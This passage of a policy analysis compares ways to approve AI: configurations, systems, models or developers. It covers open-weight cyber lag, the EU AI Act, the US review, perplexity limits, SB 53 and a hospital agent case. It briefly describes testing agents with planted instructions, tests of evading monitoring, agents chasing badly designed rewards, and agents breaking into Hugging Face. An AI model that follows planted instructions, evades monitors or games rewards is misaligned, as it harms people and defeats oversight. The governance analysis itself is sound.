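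In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed models in cyber capabilities by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months before it. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber lag in October at 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 the leading open model.

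These figures suggest that a restriction imposed when a closed model comes out may matter for roughly half a year. If the regulator took 90 days to agree on the restriction, the FDA's target for deciding a 510(k), three quarters of a four-month lead would be gone. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and giving them that time is probably the best use of a restriction. Trusted organizations can use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses before others get similar capabilities without safeguards.

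The lag could be quite different for other models and other dangers. AISI tested only cyber capabilities and warns against drawing conclusions about anything else, so a regulator can't use its figures to estimate how long Fable 5's biology classifier will be useful. AISI also doesn't assume that open models will make the same large jump in cyber capability that it saw in two closed models in April 2026. The two institutes later found Kimi K3 well behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks.

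The tests may also misstate the gap. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Interconnects notes that Epoch's index uses simple, standardized setups instead of products like Claude Code, so the gap between finished products may be different. Price also matters. AISI calculates that one long run on a simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger.

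### What open release offers

A regulator that refuses or delays an open release also gives up benefits. Researchers can examine a model's internals only if they have the weights. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier, and AISI's transparency team depends on access to weights. Users with the weights can also keep their data private, adapt the model to their work and pay only for computing.

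Open weights make organizations less dependent on a few providers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the June 12 order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Such an order could not have switched off a model customers were running on their own machines. This makes a dangerous model hard to recall, but it also protects a hospital or a small country from decisions made elsewhere that would cut off a system it relies on.

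The industry letter defending open weights that Microsoft (2026) published accepts that developers lose control after release, but argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that attackers adapt faster, since a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both can be right, depending on the capability. Defenders benefit from a tool that finds software flaws if they can install the fixes quickly, but it is harder to see how they would benefit from public access to a model that helps design biological weapons.

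A release test should therefore apply only above a set level of dangerous capability, so that developers can publish most open models without it. Below that level, open weights make configuration approval easier for a business that wants to comply. If Mason-2 were open, Larch's assessor could hash the weights without having to trust the provider. Larch could also keep running the approved version for as long as its certificate was renewed, even if the developer stopped offering it.

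## Choosing what to approve: a configuration, a system, a model or a developer

With open weights, a regulator has to judge the model itself, because users can replace everything around it. If the model is closed, the regulator can approve a configuration, as Larch Bank's certificate does, a system for a stated purpose, or the model. It can also put duties on the companies that develop models, without approving any product. Governments already use versions of the system, model and developer approaches, and each has a different trigger for review and a different rule for changes.

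### Systems: the EU's high-risk rules

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. It lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit and sorting emergency patients by urgency. It also covers many AI systems in products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices. The high-risk duties start in December 2027 for the listed uses and later for AI in those products.

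Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider (the company that sells it under its own name) must check it against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, then sign a declaration that it complies. This check is called a conformity assessment. For most of the listed uses, the provider does it without an outside assessor. Independent bodies assess some biometric systems, and medical devices follow the procedure in medical device law.

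The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and it replaces the underlying language model without having planned for this in the first assessment. The rankings might become less accurate or less fair to some groups, so the company would probably need a new assessment. It wouldn't need one to correct a label on the screen.

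When a system keeps learning after its sale, the Act doesn't treat changes as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The FDA's predetermined change control plans are similar, but the FDA reviews each plan before authorizing it, whereas a provider that assesses its own system under the Act also approves its own plan. Such a provider could describe future changes so broadly that almost nothing would count as substantial, and an authority would notice only when it inspected the documentation.

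A deployer becomes the provider, with the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider must then supply information and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk use. National authorities can order a system off the market, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

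This approach has an advantage on an API, where the provider can't see what a customer's software does, because it makes customers responsible for the purpose they choose. It also avoids requiring a new approval for each edit to a prompt. But an agent's purpose can be a poor guide to the damage it could do. Larch Bank's coding agent isn't on the high-risk list, although it could leak secrets or put dangerous code into the bank's systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules on use can also burden developers, because compliance costs deter customers from adopting their models.

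### Models: the EU's rules and the US review

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Their providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk" must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations. The provider has to notify the European Commission but doesn't need its permission to release the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers and restrict or recall models.

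The Commission's guidelines also suggest that a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes far less computing, and writing a new scaffold requires no training.

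The EU's code of practice partly fills this gap. Developers who sign it agree to evaluate a model with scaffolds, tools and an inference budget that match what a relevant attacker could assemble, and to test it in the way they expect customers to use it. They also agree to update their safety report if new tools, more inference computing or new integrations materially change what the model can do or how people use it. If the developer makes the change itself, it must update the report before the release. A signatory therefore has to consider many of the fields in a configuration certificate, but it examines representative setups and doesn't approve each customer's. Signing is voluntary, and a developer that refuses must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in another way.

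The United States began reviewing models in June 2026, when President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The process has roughly four steps.

1. A developer volunteers its model for a classified test of cyber capabilities, which the National Security Agency administers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).
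2. The government uses the result to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model", as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* explains.
3. If it is, the government gets up to 30 days of access before anyone else outside the company. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a draft from May allowed 90.
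4. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, who use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure before the public release (California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*).

The order expressly doesn't authorize mandatory licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the review has become a license in practice. Ten days after the order, the government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 26, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 release to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The think tank's argument is persuasive because a developer that has just seen a rival lose its main product has a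 strong reason to agree to a "voluntary" request.

It is much harder to find out what the reviewers examine. The administration finalized a framework for the review in August but hadn't released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists the models the framework covers among the unknowns. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two sources aren't independent. Developers outside the process therefore can't tell whether a new classifier or scaffold would require a second review.

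The best argument for approving models is that one thorough investigation can cover thousands of products, including those that people build after an open release. But a model-level decision can be too broad. The June export controls covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although the reported jailbreak concerned only Fable 5's safeguards. It can also be too narrow, since a customer may connect a harmless-looking model to a hospital's records or a bank's payment system after the review.

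### A capability limit that misses reasoning

A model-level rule also needs a way to measure the model. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to the Greek news site Infocom, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before its model crosses an agreed capability limit. For the first limit, this evidence would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI would set the limits using a measure called perplexity and other tests, but it leaves open who would enforce them.

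Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester takes a passage and records the probability p that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) before seeing it. The loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, and

perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of about 0.916 and a perplexity of 2.5. Better predictions lower both numbers.

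OpenAI's chief scientist made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most AI techniques merely harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of text, and he expects surprising new capabilities to come mainly from better prediction. If so, perplexity could be used to detect them before anyone knew which skill to test, and it would still work if AI systems were doing most of the research.

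Developers measure perplexity on the model that comes out of pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki's admission that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's loss curve, but pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

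This makes a large difference. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan compared loss with scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that blocked any model with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees the same pattern over a longer period. OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they are almost three years apart. Pretraining has improved markedly since then, so the measure may be more informative about the next few models than about these earlier ones.

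A limit on loss also wouldn't account for the scaffold, which greatly changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without changing the model. Developers also use different test texts and split them into tokens differently, so their loss figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI computed its own figures with internal code, and Infocom cites TechCrunch's observation that outsiders can't verify them.

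Perplexity is still useful because a developer can measure it early. Kaplan agrees that it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and a forecast at that stage leaves time to prepare safeguards. He doesn't want it to be the only limit, partly because developers would then rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach agents to chase scores. IT之家 reports that he would add tests of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, auditors inside the company, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. Most of these additions concern the developer's behavior, which a regulator can also address directly.

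### Developers: regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI rules should apply to large developers, which could be identified by their annual spending on AI research or computing. They object to training-compute thresholds because small models trained with newer methods can outperform larger ones. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, the threshold in an earlier California bill, but was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models.

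Even measuring the computing used to train a model is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computing that produced artificial training data, or a failed run it had to restart. If a model keeps learning from its users, every conversation might count as training. Regulators could answer these questions, but their answers would be complicated, would soon go out of date, and might differ from state to state.

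Ball and Ramakrishnan's stronger argument is that some dangers don't come from a released product. Someone may steal a developer's algorithmic secrets, or an employee may sabotage its safety systems. A model may also become dangerous during training, before there is a finished version to approve. Bank and insurance regulators face a similar problem with financial products that change quickly, and they supervise the whole company. Doing the same for AI in the United States would mean supervising five to ten firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still allow specific rules about models as part of that supervision.

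California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes fairly close to this. Its full duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They can change the framework without permission but must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company with all these duties.

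The law still depends on a compute threshold to define a frontier model, which may already be a problem. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. A single model trained with more than that brings a developer under the law. But if California counts compute the way Anthropic does, the company didn't have to publish a release report for most of those models.

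*Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's SB 53, defends the law as a way to gather evidence. Companies know most about the risks, so the law lets them design their own precautions and requires them to disclose the results, while government bodies check their claims. The report concludes that how well this works will depend partly on early choices, including which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports, and that California needs a stronger group of evaluators. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks.

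The federal government has a voluntary counterpart, a White House accord that six companies signed in September. A December meeting set dates for it. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring model safety by December 31, 2026. By the end of January, companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls and aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance. The accord isn't enforceable, but Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that such commitments can influence what people later consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

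A company can satisfy company-level rules on paper without following them in practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone can write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game. He cites Anthropic, which wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own scaling policy, and interprets this as one document for the law and another for real use. Having two documents doesn't prove bad faith, since a legal filing and an internal policy can serve different purposes, but an auditor would need to check which one the staff follow. Company-level rules also largely miss deployers, because a small company can build a dangerous agent on someone else's model without spending enough to attract a regulator's attention.

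### What configuration approval adds

Of the four options, only configuration approval ties permission to a record of what ran. It would have covered the changes to Claude Code's prompt and effort setting, which did not alter the model, the developer or the product's purpose. It also allows one version of a model to stay available when another loses approval.

The main objection to approving specific configurations is the volume of work. With a product that changes as often as Claude Code, the regulator would mostly be checking the developer's own decisions about which releases needed approval, so the scheme would depend on supervising the company anyway.

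The US government has very little capacity for either job. CAISI, its AI testing body, has changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. If test runs cost about $3,000 per configuration, its whole budget would cover about 3,300 configurations, with nothing left for staff.

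### One hospital agent under all four

Suppose a hospital called Alder uses an agent, built on a closed model accessed through an API, to answer staff questions about hospital procedures. In May its engineers add a tool that lets the agent read and edit 400,000 patients' records. In September the emergency department starts using the agent to decide which patients a doctor should see first. The model's weights stay the same throughout. We can compare the four approaches by applying each one to Alder.

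Under **configuration approval**, the certificate lapses in May because Alder has added a tool and widened the agent's permissions. Before approving the change, a reviewer could plant instructions in test records and see whether the agent follows them. The reviewer might then allow the agent to read only one patient's file at a time and require a person to confirm each edit. Alder would need another approval in September for the new use. If Alder didn't apply, the model's provider might notice the new tool definition but couldn't see how much access the hospital's credentials gave the agent.

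The **system** rules of the AI Act probably wouldn't require a conformity assessment in May, since answering staff questions from records isn't itself a listed use. Privacy law would still apply. The system rules would require an assessment in September, because the Act lists emergency patient triage. By changing the system's purpose, Alder would have become its provider and would have to assess it. Alder might be able to do this without an outside assessor, unless the software also counted as a medical device. The assessment would rightly cover accuracy and human oversight, but the agent would already have had access to the records for four months.

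A **model** regulator would have no reason to act in either month. If the developer had tested the model thoroughly before release, Alder might know how often the model follows planted instructions. Under the EU code, the developer might have to update its safety report if hospitals everywhere began connecting the model to records, but a single hospital doing so probably wouldn't require an update. The US review would be even less informative about Alder's situation, since its benchmark covers cyber capabilities.

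SB 53 regulates the **developer**, and Alder isn't one. If the agent leaked every record, the model's developer probably wouldn't have to report it, because the law defines critical incidents more narrowly. They include catastrophic harm, the theft of weights that leads to death or injury, and a loss of control that injures someone. Supervising the developer could still have helped earlier, for example by revealing that the developer had ignored warnings about planted instructions.

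Configuration approval catches the change that most endangers patients' privacy, and system approval catches the one that most directly affects their treatment. If 5,000 hospitals each made four such changes a year, reviewers would receive 20,000 applications, and test runs at $3,000 each would cost $60 million. A regulator could reduce this workload and cost by exempting agents that only read a few files and requiring approval when an agent can edit records, send them elsewhere or rank patients. A separate model-level ceiling would address dangers that don't depend on the hospital, such as the model's ability to take over a computer network.

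### Matching the unit to the route

| Unit of approval | Developer's own product | API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Good fit, because the developer controls most fields. Frequent releases need an envelope | Suits deployers with reduced safeguards or dangerous permissions. Others can use the provider's basic approval | Binds businesses that an inspector can visit, but not anonymous users |
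| System and purpose | Suits products with one main use. Poor fit for a general assistant | Good fit, because the customer chooses the purpose and answers for it | Works for known businesses, as on an API |
| Model | Sets a ceiling for every product, but a separate check must cover safeguards | Covers scaffolds no stronger than the tester's. Misses customers' permissions | Essential, and it has to come before publication |
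| Developer | Covers training, internal use, release gates and logs | Covers the provider's conduct but not its customers' | Covers the developer's conduct up to publication, but not what users do afterwards |
| Model ceiling, with configuration approval for a few high-risk uses | Test dangerous capabilities once, then review products that rely on strong safeguards | Let most customers start at once. Review agents that move money, edit medical records or control equipment | Test before release, then review high-risk businesses that run the model |
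| Developer audits, with a configuration envelope | An auditor samples releases and checks them against the log | An auditor checks the provider's controls. Customers with dangerous permissions need their own inspections | Useful only before publication |
| System rules, with a configuration record | The record helps show whether a change was substantial | The deployer keeps the record, and the provider confirms the model version | The deployer can hash the weights itself |
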